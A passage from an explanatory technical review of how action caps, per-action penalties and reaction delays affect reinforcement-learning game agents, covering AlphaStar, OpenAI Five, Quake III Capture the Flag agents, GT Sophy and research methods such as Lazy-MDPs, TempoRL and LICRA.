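| No limit | – | 1,392 | 59% | 64% |

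The Elo formula used in chess has powers of 10 instead of e, and would turn the gap between the standard agent and the 10% agent into a win rate of 91%. The paper's first formula probably understates the stronger player's chance of winning when the gap is large. For example, the weakest built-in opponent has a rating of 418 on this scale, so the formula gives it only a 74% chance of beating a program that does nothing. The choice of formula matters less for gaps of 100 to 150 points.

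The agent's rating was four points lower with the cap halved, a difference that chance could produce. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, and luck alone would move it by roughly five to eight points. Either the agent would rarely have taken more than 11 actions in five seconds, or the extra actions barely improved its play. In both cases, the standard cap put little pressure on the agent to ration its actions.

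Each extra action helped the agents much less as they got more of them. The first 26 actions a minute added 1,145 points, the next 40 added 274, and the next 66 added 117. The last 132, which took the agents from half the cap to the full cap, added four points.

With a tenth of the standard allowance, the agent was still far stronger than the "elite" built-in opponent (rated 603) and would win 79% or 91% of their games, depending on which of the two formulas is used. Its 26 actions a minute would appear as at most 79 APM on the game's counter, below the average of 90 that Peters and colleagues found among people. An agent that lost nine actions in ten at random would hardly play that well, so this one must have learned to play well with few actions.

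DeepMind measured only AlphaStar's strength, so how it did so is unknown. The agent may have given up micromanagement and kept to economic orders, as Vinyals says the early low-APM agents did. It may have done more with each action, since a single action could send its entire army somewhere. Saving actions for battles is the least likely explanation, because the cap allowed only about two actions per five seconds and wasn't spread over a longer period, which left the agent almost nothing to save.

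### Why a looser cap made the agent weaker

The two agents with looser limits did worse than the standard one, by 129 and 148 points. Vinyals and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that an agent allowed more actions may focus more of its learning on "refining micro-tactics than on learning diverse strategies".

The paper's remarks on exploration help explain this suggestion. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. When it first tries flying units, it will handle them badly and lose, and training will steer it away from them, even if they would win more games once mastered. The better it controls its ground units, the more its results suffer when it experiments. Extra actions improve that control, so they could make the agent settle on its first successful strategy sooner. Training would not expose this weakness, because the agent met only itself and its own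 earlier versions, which fought in the same way. The test opponents, however, included 17 agents that DeepMind had trained to follow particular strategies, such as an attack with cannons built near the enemy base or an early switch to flying units. A one-sided agent might do poorly against some of those.

Short training runs with few kinds of opponent tend to narrow an agent's play. When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's training method with far less computing power, their main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and did so every time they repeated the run. But they did not vary the cap, so their result supports only part of the argument.

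Human players make a similar trade-off. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, observed that players of the original StarCraft who concentrate too much on micromanagement may let their economy fall behind. These players run short of attention during a game, whereas the AlphaStar team's guess is about what an agent learns over millions of games.

The experiment does not rule out other explanations. The ablation gave each agent 10 billion training steps, where a step is one decision. An agent that acts twice as often uses about twice as many steps per game, so it learns from the results of about half as many games. The agents with looser caps may have had less practice. The differences in rating could also be due to chance. The 11,000 games make each rating precise for the agent that played them, but training the same agent again can produce a stronger or weaker one, and the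 paper gives only one rating for each cap.

Both the guess and the rival explanation would be easy to check. If looser caps narrow an agent's strategy, the uncapped agent should have built fewer kinds of unit than the standard one. DeepMind published such counts for its full training run but not for the ablation. To test the explanation based on training steps, one could give each agent the same number of games instead of the same number of steps.

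The experiment was also small. It used only one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, as well as only one map. Its 10 billion training steps would take about two days at the learning speed the paper reports, while the agents that played on the public servers trained for 44 days. The ablation also left out "exploiters", additional agents that find the main agent's weaknesses and so push it to broaden its play. In the same short test, with the standard cap, adding two kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. An agent trained for longer and with exploiters may well have learned to use actions that the short-run agent had no use for. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that removing the cap would have weakened the final AlphaStar, or that halving the cap would have done almost no harm.

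### Capping an agent that has not trained under the cap

Vinyals and colleagues report that the standard cap did not affect the imitation-trained agent's performance when it played against itself. The agent had human timing and seldom needed more than 22 actions in five seconds, so AlphaStar did not have to slow down to meet the cap when it began reinforcement learning.

Tighter limits should affect such an agent differently from one that trained under them. Suppose it issues 20 actions in a window that allows 5, and the monitoring layer ignores the excess, as the 2018 software did. The game then receives the first 5, whether or not they are the most valuable. An agent that trained under the limit can learn to put its most valuable actions first, or to choose a strategy that needs fewer actions. Comparing the two agents under the same cap would show how much training under a cap helps.

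DeepMind's figures do not allow a direct comparison of the imitation agent with the trained agents, because the imitation agent's results are win rates against a copy of itself and the trained agents' results are ratings against a varied set of opponents. But the imitation agent was also rated in the short test, at 936 points, which allows a rough comparison. The agent that trained with a tenth of the standard allowance reached 1,145, so reinforcement learning more than made up for the loss of nine-tenths of the actions. However, reinforcement learning improves an agent's play with or without a cap. To isolate the benefit of adapting to a cap, DeepMind would have had to train an agent with the full allowance, cut its allowance to a tenth, and rate it against the agent that had trained with a tenth from the start.

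A cap that greatly weakens an existing system at first may weaken it much less after its developers have trained it under the cap.

### Later StarCraft agents

Later developers reported their agents' strength more carefully than the limits on them. TStarBot-X, the best documented of these agents, peaked at 609 APM and 519 EPM against people, about half of AlphaStar's highest APM as Zerg and under two-thirds of its highest EPM. It beat two players of Master rank 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters, players in the top league, 7–0 and 4–1. Han and colleagues argued from these low speeds that their agent gained little from its convenient interface. But they acknowledged that it needed no camera, so it never had to use actions to look around, and that it could select and command units in one step, which no person can do.

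*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) presented an agent that needed about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power. According to the abstract, the agent defeated Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals at a live event. Liu gives its average speed as 250 to 400 APM, which is faster than AlphaStar with two of the three races and possibly with all three. Liu also infers from videos that it played without a camera. Liu's estimate of 295 EPM is weaker evidence, because it rests on the assumption that the agent wasted as few actions as AlphaStar did.

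SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, claimed that its agent DI-star played as well as top professionals after five weeks of training. This claim is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the agent played. An agent that matches professionals by taking effective actions in battle at twice their rate may be a much worse strategist than they are.

SenseTime has released DI-star's code, and Tencent has released TStarBot-X and its trained network. Anyone with enough computing power could therefore run the experiment that DeepMind left out, by training one of these agents under several caps and recording how it uses its actions as well as how often it wins.

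## Do agents learn when to act if each action has a price?

In simpler games, researchers have run experiments similar to the one DeepMind left out. Some gave an agent a fixed penalty for each action. Others let it hold one action for many steps, so it made fewer decisions. Agents trained with a penalty often kept most of their score while acting on a small share of steps, mostly at moments that mattered. But too high a penalty could stop an agent from acting at all, and ordinary learning methods sometimes worked poorly with a penalty of any size.

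### When an action is worth its price

Suppose an agent can do nothing, or follow some other default, for free, and pays a price η for any other action. It then maximises

total reward − η × (number of actions).

Let Q(s, a) be the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays on as well as it can, less the price of its later actions. It should act in s only if

max Q(s, a) − Q(s, default) > η,

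which means that its best action has to beat the default by more than the price. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, call the left-hand side the "lazy-gap" and prove that an agent following this rule plays optimally. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step.) The gap can be small because nothing the agent does would make a difference, or because the default is already doing the right thing.

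A fixed budget puts an implicit price on every action. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) points out that an agent that has spent its budget can take only the null action. Each action therefore limits what the agent can do later, and its price is whatever the agent could have gained by saving that part of the budget. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which studies assistants that decide whether to step in or stay silent, uses the economists' term "shadow price" for this. In its model, the best assistant stays silent whenever the benefit of stepping in is no greater than the shadow price.

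In an invented case, an agent faces five moments in a row. Each has a one-in-five chance of being decisive, in which case acting gains 10 points. Otherwise the moment is ordinary, and acting gains 1. The agent finds out which kind it is only when the moment arrives. If a single moment remains, a saved action is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points on average. If two remain, the agent uses the action at once in a decisive moment and otherwise waits, so the action is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 4.24. The same step gives 5.39 for three moments and 6.31 for four. An agent that has one action at the first of the five moments therefore gives up 6.31 points by using it there. Similar sums give the price when it has more actions:

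| Actions left at the first of five moments | Price of using one now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.31 |
| 2 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0 |

Acting at an ordinary moment gains only 1 point, so the agent should let the first one pass unless it has five actions, enough for every moment. If the first moment were unexpectedly worth 2 points, the agent should act with three actions left but wait with two. Saving an action also becomes less valuable as time runs out. At the fifth moment, the agent has no later use for its last action, so it should act if doing so gains even 1 point.

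Under its 2019 cap, AlphaStar gave up almost nothing by acting when no battle was about to start, because unused actions did not carry over. It may have given up little by acting in battle too, since halving the cap barely changed its rating.

### Fewer decisions, much the same behaviour

Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017), in *Learning to Repeat*, built agents that can make one decision and hold it for many steps, as a driver holds down the accelerator. One neural network picks an action, and another picks how many steps to repeat it. They tested the method, called FiGAR, on 31 games for the Atari 2600 console, five simulated physics tasks and a car-racing simulator, and reported that the learning algorithms performed better with it than without it. In one Atari game, the agent waits for a car to pass by holding "down". Pressing "down" does nothing at that point, but a counter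 of inputs would record an action on every step.

In FiGAR, one network picks the action and another sets the duration without receiving that choice as input. In *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), the agent instead chooses an action first and then decides how long to hold it. On three small grids with cliffs, TempoRL agents averaged 5 to 8 decisions per attempt, against 28 to 84 for an ordinary learner. Part of that difference came from how fast each agent learned. When both explored at a low, constant rate, the ordinary learner found the goal sooner and its averages fell to between 15 and 28.

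In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the TempoRL agent made about 50 decisions per attempt, a third as many as an ordinary agent made. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it reached the same final score as an ordinary agent did, with about a third fewer decisions.

The decisions also came at sensible points. On one grid, the agent made a decision at the start, after clearing the cliff, and when it turned down towards the goal. It made one more on the way across because it could hold an action for at most seven steps. In Mountain Car, it held "left" to build momentum and switched direction once it had enough to clear the hill.

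The game received an input on every step and decisions carried no penalty, so these agents were not rationing their actions. TempoRL makes fewer decisions because holding an action for many steps helps it learn faster. On the cliff grid, it began making more decisions again after about 6,000 training attempts. By then the agent had learned that several durations led to equally good results, and the software chose among them at random. Even a tiny penalty per decision would have broken those ties in favour of fewer decisions.

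Choosing how long to hold each action sometimes improved play. In the Atari game Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road as often as possible. The ordinary agent pressed the same key almost constantly, did not learn to dodge cars properly, and made about 25 crossings. The TempoRL agent learned when to interrupt a long hold and came close to the maximum of 34 crossings.

Jacq and colleagues object that an agent of this kind doesn't exactly learn when to act, because one of its chosen actions is always in effect. It never hands control to anything else, so we can't tell from its decisions where its choices matter.

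### Fewer actions with little loss

To measure how often an agent's choices matter, Jacq and colleagues let it hand control to a default policy that pressed buttons at random. On every step, the agent either paid the price and picked its own action or left the choice to the default for free. They tried six prices, from 0.005 to 0.2, on six Atari games in which a learner has to explore a lot to find the rewards. They compared the scores with those of a standard agent called DQN, which learns to estimate Q and takes the action with the highest estimate. The best results they describe, each averaged over three training runs, were these:

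| Game | Steps on which the agent took control | Score, as a share of DQN's |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | under 10% | almost 100% |
| Private Eye | 20% | over 100% |
| Zaxxon | under 30% | 80% |

In a fourth game, Frostbite, agents trained with small penalties for acting scored twice as much as DQN. In most cases, acting less often did not lower the score much.

The comparison makes the priced agents look somewhat better than they are. Gravitar and Private Eye give rewards so rarely that DQN plays them badly, which makes it easier to match. The random default also sent the game an input on every step the agent left to it, so the total number of inputs did not fall. The experiment therefore shows that the agent's own choices mattered on only a minority of steps, not that it could have done nothing on the rest.

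Random moves can also help an agent during training. Jacq and colleagues showed this on a grid called Key-Door-Treasure, where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The first room also held an apple with a small reward. Without a penalty for acting, the agent usually settled for the apple. With a penalty of 0.03 per action, it made more of its moves at random, wandered past the apple, and eventually found the key and the treasure. The same effect may explain the high score in Frostbite. This explanation resembles the AlphaStar team's guess about why looser caps weakened their agent, though their cap added no random moves.

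### Actions concentrated where they matter

A good score from few actions doesn't show where the agent chose to act. To test this, Jacq and colleagues first built a grid where the right places to act were obvious. The agent must cross three rivers by slippery bridges. It loses 100 points for falling in and gains 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy walks perfectly on land but moves at random on the bridges. If the price is low enough for the agent to act at all, the best policy takes control only on the bridges. This confirms that the method works, but on a problem where the agent had nothing to gain by acting anywhere else.

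Key-Door-Treasure without the apple is a harder test because the default policy moves at random everywhere, so acting helps at least a little in most places. As the price per action rose from 0.008 to 0.05, the best policy stopped acting in the open parts of the rooms but still acted at the passages between rooms and near the treasure.

Agents trained on Atari games behaved similarly. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent took control only moments before the ball arrived. In Bowling, it aimed the throw and then left the controls alone while the ball rolled, since it could no longer affect the ball. In Ms. Pac-Man, it mostly left its moves to chance until ghosts came close. The evidence for these games is a series of screenshots, with no count of how many actions came at decisive moments.

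Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Timing is Everything* with LICRA, a method that trains one network to propose an action and a second to decide whether to carry it out. The agent drove a car on a single-lane road, where it lost speed unless it accelerated. Each use of the accelerator or brake deducted a fixed amount from the agent's reward, plus more for harder use. The car also incurred a penalty for driving too slowly in three zones, with a different penalty in each. As the researchers raised the fixed deduction, the agent prioritised the zone with the highest penalty and kept up its speed there. Because the researchers had set the penalties themselves, they could measure whether the agent acted where it mattered most, without judging by eye which actions were important. The result is an average over five training runs.

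None of these experiments shows an agent shifting actions from quiet moments to decisive ones. Without a price, an agent could already act on every step, so the price could only make it drop actions. Researchers would have to fix the total number of actions, so that only their timing could vary, to show such a shift.

*Learning When to Refine* (2026) uses such a design outside games, in a program that simulates a physical system step by step. A controller chooses to make 0, 1, 2 or 4 corrections at each step. The total number of corrections is fixed, and the software blocks any choice that would make that total impossible to reach exactly. The adaptive methods compared in this way all make the same number of corrections, so a difference in accuracy can't come from one making more. In a game, one could compare an agent that spreads a fixed number of actions evenly with one that has learned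 when to use them.

A price per action can also lead an agent to do more with each one. Mguni and colleagues describe a six-by-six grid on which every move costs 1, however long it is, and wind blows the agent diagonally across one corner for free. The best plan is to wait two steps while the wind carries the agent to the edge of the windy area, then cross the remaining half of the grid in a single jump, for a total cost of 1. In their driving tasks, the cost rose with the square of the acceleration, which makes large actions less attractive.

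### Where these methods fail

The price has to suit the game. On the grid with the apple, an agent charged 0.03 per action found the treasure, while one charged 0.05 never took control. Without the apple, the best policy at 0.05 still acted in the passages. The apple may explain some of the difference, but a learning agent also loses reward on its attempts before it has found the treasure, and may stop acting before it discovers that acting would increase its total reward.

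Jacq and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale when they trained agents on 60 Atari games with a half-trained DQN as the default policy. With a single price of 0.05 for every game, agents learned faster than when starting from scratch, but their final results were no better. Choosing the best price for each game afterwards gave a significant gain, but a developer would not know those prices in advance.

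Strict budgets make exploration difficult too. Mguni and colleagues gave a simulated car limited fuel, which it used by accelerating or braking, and penalized it heavily for running out. Most of the standard methods they tried learned nothing, probably because the car ran out of fuel before it learned to drive. LICRA could save fuel while exploring by leaving the controls alone. One standard method matched it in some training runs but was slower and less reliable.

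Ordinary agents also struggled with a fixed penalty per action. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, a standard algorithm called PPO got worse during training when the penalty was 10 or 20 points. Learning was more stable with LICRA, which decides separately whether to act. Mguni and his co-authors trained both of LICRA's networks with PPO and got a final score of 59 in Lunar Lander with a 5-point penalty, against 50 for PPO alone. In a highway driving task, LICRA scored 2.63 and PPO alone scored 0.24.

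These scores compare two ways of learning under the same costs. They don't measure how much better an agent would have played if its actions had been free. In Lunar Lander, LICRA also did best when actions were free, so not all of its advantage comes from better rationing. In the driving task, the standard agents were also at a disadvantage because they chose their acceleration from a continuous range. They would hardly ever choose exactly zero, so they incurred the fixed cost on almost every step.

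Some tasks give an agent few chances to repeat an action safely. In Biedenkapp and colleagues' version of Lunar Lander, which did not penalize decisions, the TempoRL agent learned to make a new decision at nearly every step. They also tested agents on balancing a pendulum, where holding an action too long almost always overshoots the balance point. They scored each agent by its average reward over training, on a scale with a maximum of 1. An ordinary agent scored 0.92 and TempoRL 0.88 to 0.90, though TempoRL eventually needed only about half as many decisions. FiGAR scored 0.76 when it could hold an action for at most two steps, and 0.24 when it could hold one for up to twenty. They had to rebuild FiGAR because its code was not public, so the original might have done better.

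### Training with a price and throttling afterwards

Training with a price on each action, like training under a cap, lets an agent learn a plan that needs fewer actions. Suppose a narrow path earns 20 points but takes 10 precise actions, while a wide road earns 16 points and takes 3 actions. An agent trained without a price learns to take the path. At a price of 1 point per action, the path nets 10 points and the road nets 13, so an agent trained with the price learns to take the road. If a developer then limits both agents to three actions, the agent trained with the price still earns 16 points before the price is deducted, while the other runs out of actions partway along the path.

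The developer could try to reduce the harm from throttling by letting the agent keep only its most important actions, but would need a good measure of importance. Jacq and colleagues compared three such measures on Key-Door-Treasure. The difference between the best and second-best actions marked every step of the best route as equally important, so an agent throttled by this measure would spread its actions evenly along the route. The difference between the best and worst actions mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure, so an agent throttled by it would save too many actions for the end. Only the third measure, the lazy-gap, singled out picking up the key, passing through the doors and reaching the treasure.

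An agent with a limited number of actions also needs to know how many it has left, because whether an action is worth taking depends on that. Mguni and colleagues therefore include the number of remaining actions in what the agent observes, and penalise it heavily for exceeding the limit. Researchers have begun to train language models in a similar way. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) writes the remaining budget into the text the model reads, and *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a model to allocate a limited number of searches. An agent trained with many budgets might adapt to a new cap without further training.

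None of these experiments compared an agent trained under a cap with one that had the same cap imposed only after training. The agent trained under the cap would not necessarily be stronger, because such training can fail, as it did for most of the standard methods in the fuel test. When it fails, a developer might get better results by adding the cap after training.

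## What changes when an agent's reactions are slowed?

A reaction delay makes an agent choose each action from an out-of-date view of the game, so the agent has to predict what the situation will be when the action takes effect. The delay doesn't limit how many actions the agent can take, so it gives the agent no new reason to avoid wasted clicks. In tests from 2018 to 2022, agents that had trained with roughly human delays still beat strong players at Quake III Arena and drove faster laps than the best human drivers in Gran Turismo. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 with a delay of about a fifth of a second. Similar delays hurt agents' performance much more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game that people play at the limit of their reaction time.

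### Acting on old information

Suppose a cart stands 1 metre to the right of a line it should follow. At each step, an agent sees the cart's position and orders a sideways shift. Without a delay, it orders 1 metre to the left and the cart is back on the line at the next step. Now let every order take effect one step late. This invented example compares an agent that ignores the delay with one that remembers the order it has just sent:

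| Distance from the line at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that ignores the delay | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent that remembers its last order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, both agents still see the cart a metre off the line. The agent that ignores the delay orders the same correction again, so the cart overshoots and swings from side to side for ever. The other agent accounts for the correction already on its way and orders nothing more, so the delay slows it by only one step.

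The successful agent uses the standard treatment of delay. If actions take effect d steps late, the last observation alone doesn't tell an agent enough to choose well. It also needs the actions it has sent since, which have yet to take effect. Its state then becomes

(s_t, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1}),

where s_t is the situation it sees at step t and the other terms are the d pending actions, oldest first. With this enlarged state, the delayed game is an ordinary Markov decision process again, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

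The drawback is the number of states. If the agent has |A| possible actions and a delay of d steps, each situation in the game becomes |A|^d different states. With ten actions and a five-step delay, that is 100,000 states for every situation. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) cites a 2008 paper by Walsh and co-authors showing that this growth makes the approach impractical. Walsh's group proposed that the agent instead use a model of the game to simulate its pending actions, estimate the situation in which its next action will take effect, and choose an action for that situation. In theory, this works if the game has only a little randomness.

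Prediction can't make up for a delay when something unpredictable happens. If a gust of wind pushes the cart a metre off the line, the agent that remembers its orders needs two steps to bring it back, instead of the one it would need without a delay. An unexpected move by an opponent has the same effect. How much this matters depends on how much warning the game gives. An agent that reacts in 250 milliseconds can block an attack that takes 300 to land, but it has to guess against one that takes 200. A longer delay may therefore hardly hurt an agent's play up to some point and hurt it a great deal beyond that. It may even lead the agent to act more often, since an agent without time to see an attack and respond may block whenever it suspects one.

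The example also suggests that an agent trained without a delay might behave like the one that sends the cart from side to side if a developer adds a delay later, because both have learned to act as if their orders take effect immediately.

### OpenAI Five's fixed pace

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five observed every fourth frame and returned one action per hero, so each hero could take 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes, so the team could take 2,250 actions a minute. No copy could save an unused action for later or pass it to a teammate, so the pace was in effect a strict burst limit of one action per hero every 133 milliseconds.

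On average, the agent used little more than a third of its allowance. OpenAI (2018) gave its rate as 150 to 170 actions per minute in a June announcement, without explaining how it counted them. The agent presumably did nothing on most of the other steps. A hero ordered to walk somewhere keeps walking, so it often needs no new order for a while. Some of the no-ops may also have been mistakes, because Berner and colleagues note that the software turned any action with an invalid target into a no-op. The average doesn't show whether the cap limited the agent during fights. It also doesn't suggest that the agent was rationing its actions, because it couldn't save a skipped action for later.

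Dota 2 itself forces players to ration some actions. After a hero uses a powerful ability, the player has to wait out a "cooldown" before using it again, so people tend to hold such abilities back in case a better opportunity comes along. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five used these abilities, and other resources, more readily. They were summarising human players' comments, without counts, and they don't say which habit wins more games. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether OpenAI Five saved scarce actions for decisive moments, and it suggests that the agent did so less than people do.

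### From 80 to 200 milliseconds

OpenAI's Dota 2 agent originally took an average of about 80 milliseconds to react. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, explained this delay in The Register's 2018 article *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. The agent looked at the game every four frames, so it saw an event 0 to 3 frames late, or 1.5 frames on average, and could respond on the next frame. The average delay was therefore 2.5 frames of 33 milliseconds each, or 82.5 milliseconds before rounding. An earlier OpenAI bot for one-on-one games had reacted in 67 milliseconds. People typically need about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

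In July 2018, before a public match against strong players, OpenAI announced that it had raised its agent's reaction delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It said "we haven't seen evidence of changes in gameplay" because the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

This remark rests on what the developers noticed while watching their agent. OpenAI published no games between the fast and slow versions, no count of fights won or spells dodged, and no account of what it had looked for. Since June, it had also expanded the agent's range from a fixed set of five heroes to 18 and added several important parts of Dota 2 that it had previously left out. The two versions may also have come from different training runs, since the June announcement described the agent as it stood on 6 June and the run that produced the final OpenAI Five began on 30 June. A modest effect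 of the delay would have been hard to spot among so many changes.

The remark is also about the agent's style of play, which could stay the same even if its results got worse. For example, an agent with slower reactions might choose the same fights and lose a few more of them.

OpenAI's explanation is still plausible. In Dota 2, only the player who lands the blow that kills a creature collects the gold, so this skill, called last-hitting, depends on exact timing. In June, when the agent still reacted in 80 milliseconds, the professional commentator Blitz judged its last-hitting about as good as the median player's. Yet it had already won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team in the top 1% of players, so it must have won those games mostly by other means. Blitz called its teamwork overwhelming. OpenAI thought that fast reactions mattered most in one-on-one games.

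Berner and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper where a delay of this length came from. The larger part of it saved computing time. OpenAI didn't want the game to stand still while the network chose an action, so it let the game run on to the next observation, four frames later, and only then carried out the action. The rest of the delay came from having the agent look at only every fourth frame, which OpenAI did partly to bring its reactions closer to human speed. Brockman's calculation puts this part at 1 to 4 frames. The total is therefore 5 to 8 frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, which is exactly the range that Berner and colleagues report for the final agent. The average is 217 milliseconds. The change of July 2018 was probably the addition of the four-frame wait, in which case the agent spent nearly all of its training with the delay.

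OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with 250 for humans in laboratory tests, but Berner and colleagues think that people are probably slower during a game. OpenAI Five also received everything its team could see at every step. A person must first look at the right part of the map, or click on a hero to see what it is carrying, before reacting.

The network had the information it needed to allow for the delay. Its input included the hero's previous action, which was only just taking effect. This is the simplest form of the enlarged state described above, with one pending action. The network also received an estimate of when each incoming projectile would arrive. Berner and colleagues did not present these inputs as a remedy for delay, and they report no ablation that removed them.

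OpenAI also let the agent time its actions more finely than its pace allowed, by choosing which of the next four frames each action would happen on. The agent never learned to use this option, and acting at the start of every step worked better. Waiting even one frame means acting on information that is 33 milliseconds older, so it helps only when one particular frame matters. OpenAI had written in June 2018 that timing an action to the exact frame was trivial for its agent, but this described what the software allowed rather than what the trained agent did.

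OpenAI Five's average delay was the same in every situation. AlphaStar could choose to look at the game more often during a battle and so react faster there.

### Defeats and victories with the slower reactions

OpenAI Five lost several important matches after OpenAI had slowed its reactions, and later won all of them:

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
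| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends, one game each | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

In the game OpenAI Five lost on 5 August, it played heroes chosen by the audience. Its two defeats on 22–23 August came at The International, the biggest Dota 2 tournament of the year.

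OpenAI (2019) attributed the turnaround to eight times as much training. It reported that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International, although the older version was at a disadvantage because it had trained on an earlier edition of Dota 2. OpenAI also let the public play against the final agent for four days in April 2019. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but in over two-fifths of those wins the human players had abandoned the game.

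If the 200-millisecond delay given in July 2018 and the 217-millisecond delay given in the paper refer to the same setup, the agent had the same delay when it lost as when it won. The delay evidently did not stop the agent from becoming the best in the world, at least in the restricted version of Dota 2 that OpenAI used. The agent might have become stronger still, or reached that level sooner, with a delay of 80 milliseconds, but OpenAI would have had to train a second agent for as long with the shorter delay to find out.

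The agent's style changed over those ten months. Early on, it sought large group fights and neglected to build up its resources, so it tended to win within 20 minutes or lose slowly. Later, it avoided fights when it was behind and gathered gold until it caught up. Since the delay probably stayed the same throughout, more training is the more likely cause. Anyone comparing the fast agent of June 2018 with the slower one of 2019 would therefore find large differences in style that had little to do with reaction speed.

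After the games against OG, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote on his blog that the agent's reactions seemed more believable than before, like those of a very skilled person. He didn't know whether OpenAI had added a delay, but guessed that there was a fixed one between choosing an action and carrying it out, which is close to what the paper described eight months later. If he was comparing these games with the matches of August 2018, the delay can't explain the difference he saw, because the slower reactions were already in place for those matches. In that case, his impression doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that gameplay had not changed.

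### Quake III Arena

Quake III Arena is a first-person shooting game. In its Capture the Flag mode, two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and a player who "tags" an opponent sends them back to their starting point. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents that saw the game as a stream of images and acted through a simulated gamepad. The agents won more often than strong human players. They took 258 milliseconds to respond when an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for people, and their tagging accuracy was 80%, compared with 48%.

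Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their trained agents' accuracy to about the human level, without retraining them, to measure how much better aim had helped them win. The agents then won less often, but still more often than people did.

In DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* study, published in May 2019, the agents trained with a delay that made them see everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players beat them only 21% of the time.

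DeepMind chose that lag to match the reaction times that other studies report for people who play video games. People took about twice as long in Quake III, 559 milliseconds, presumably because that figure includes the time to recognise an opponent, turn and aim. Even the agents without a lag needed 258 milliseconds to do this. If the lag simply added to that time, the slowed agents took about 525 milliseconds, so they were probably still slightly faster than people. An agent that can predict where an opponent will appear might have been faster than that.

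DeepMind's account doesn't include a win rate for the same players against agents without the delay, so it's unclear how much the delay weakened the agents. The closest comparison comes from a separate trial by Jaderberg and colleagues, in which two professional game testers played against one fixed pair of agents without a delay. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of their games. That is close to the 21% won against the delayed agents, but the testers had far more time to find the agents' weaknesses, so the similarity doesn't show that the delay had no effect.

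DeepMind also did not report whether the delay changed how the agents played. Its researchers had grouped short stretches of play into typical behaviours, such as following a teammate or waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, and counted how often agents and people showed each one. They could have checked by making the same count for the slowed agents.

Some features of the game suggest that slower reactions would weaken the agents only moderately. A team wins by capturing flags, which requires finding a way through an unfamiliar map, remembering where the flags are and working with a teammate, and none of this needs quick reactions. The agents' speed also helped them mainly at close range. At long range they were worse than people because they saw a coarser picture and had coarser controls.

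### Gran Turismo

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent Sony built for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy chose its steering and acceleration or braking ten times a second. Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 times a second and found no substantial gain above 10. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports on the paper, J. Christian Gerdes gave a physical reason: manufacturers design cars for human drivers, and a car's mechanics filter out inputs that change faster than a person could change them.

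Another referee objected that deciding ten times a second does not make an agent slow to react, and asked how GT Sophy would perform with a delay of 250 milliseconds. The agent normally responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, according to a copy of The Verge's report on the paper. Wurman and colleagues then trained versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three achieved superhuman lap times.

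A delayed agent could lose considerable speed and still be called "superhuman". In time trials in July 2021, three leading drivers tried to beat the normal agent's laps, each on a different track. Their best laps were slower by about 0.2 seconds on Lago Maggiore and by about 1.5 and 1.8 seconds on the other two tracks. On those two, a delayed agent could therefore have lost more than a second per lap and still beaten the best person, but on Lago Maggiore it could have lost no more than about 0.2 seconds.

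A single car on a track is close to the ideal case for prediction. No other drivers can do anything unexpected, and the agent receives a map of roughly the next six seconds of the course, so it does not need quick reflexes to handle a corner. At 200 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 14 metres in 250 milliseconds, but a network that knows the car's speed, direction and recent commands can learn to predict where it will be by then.

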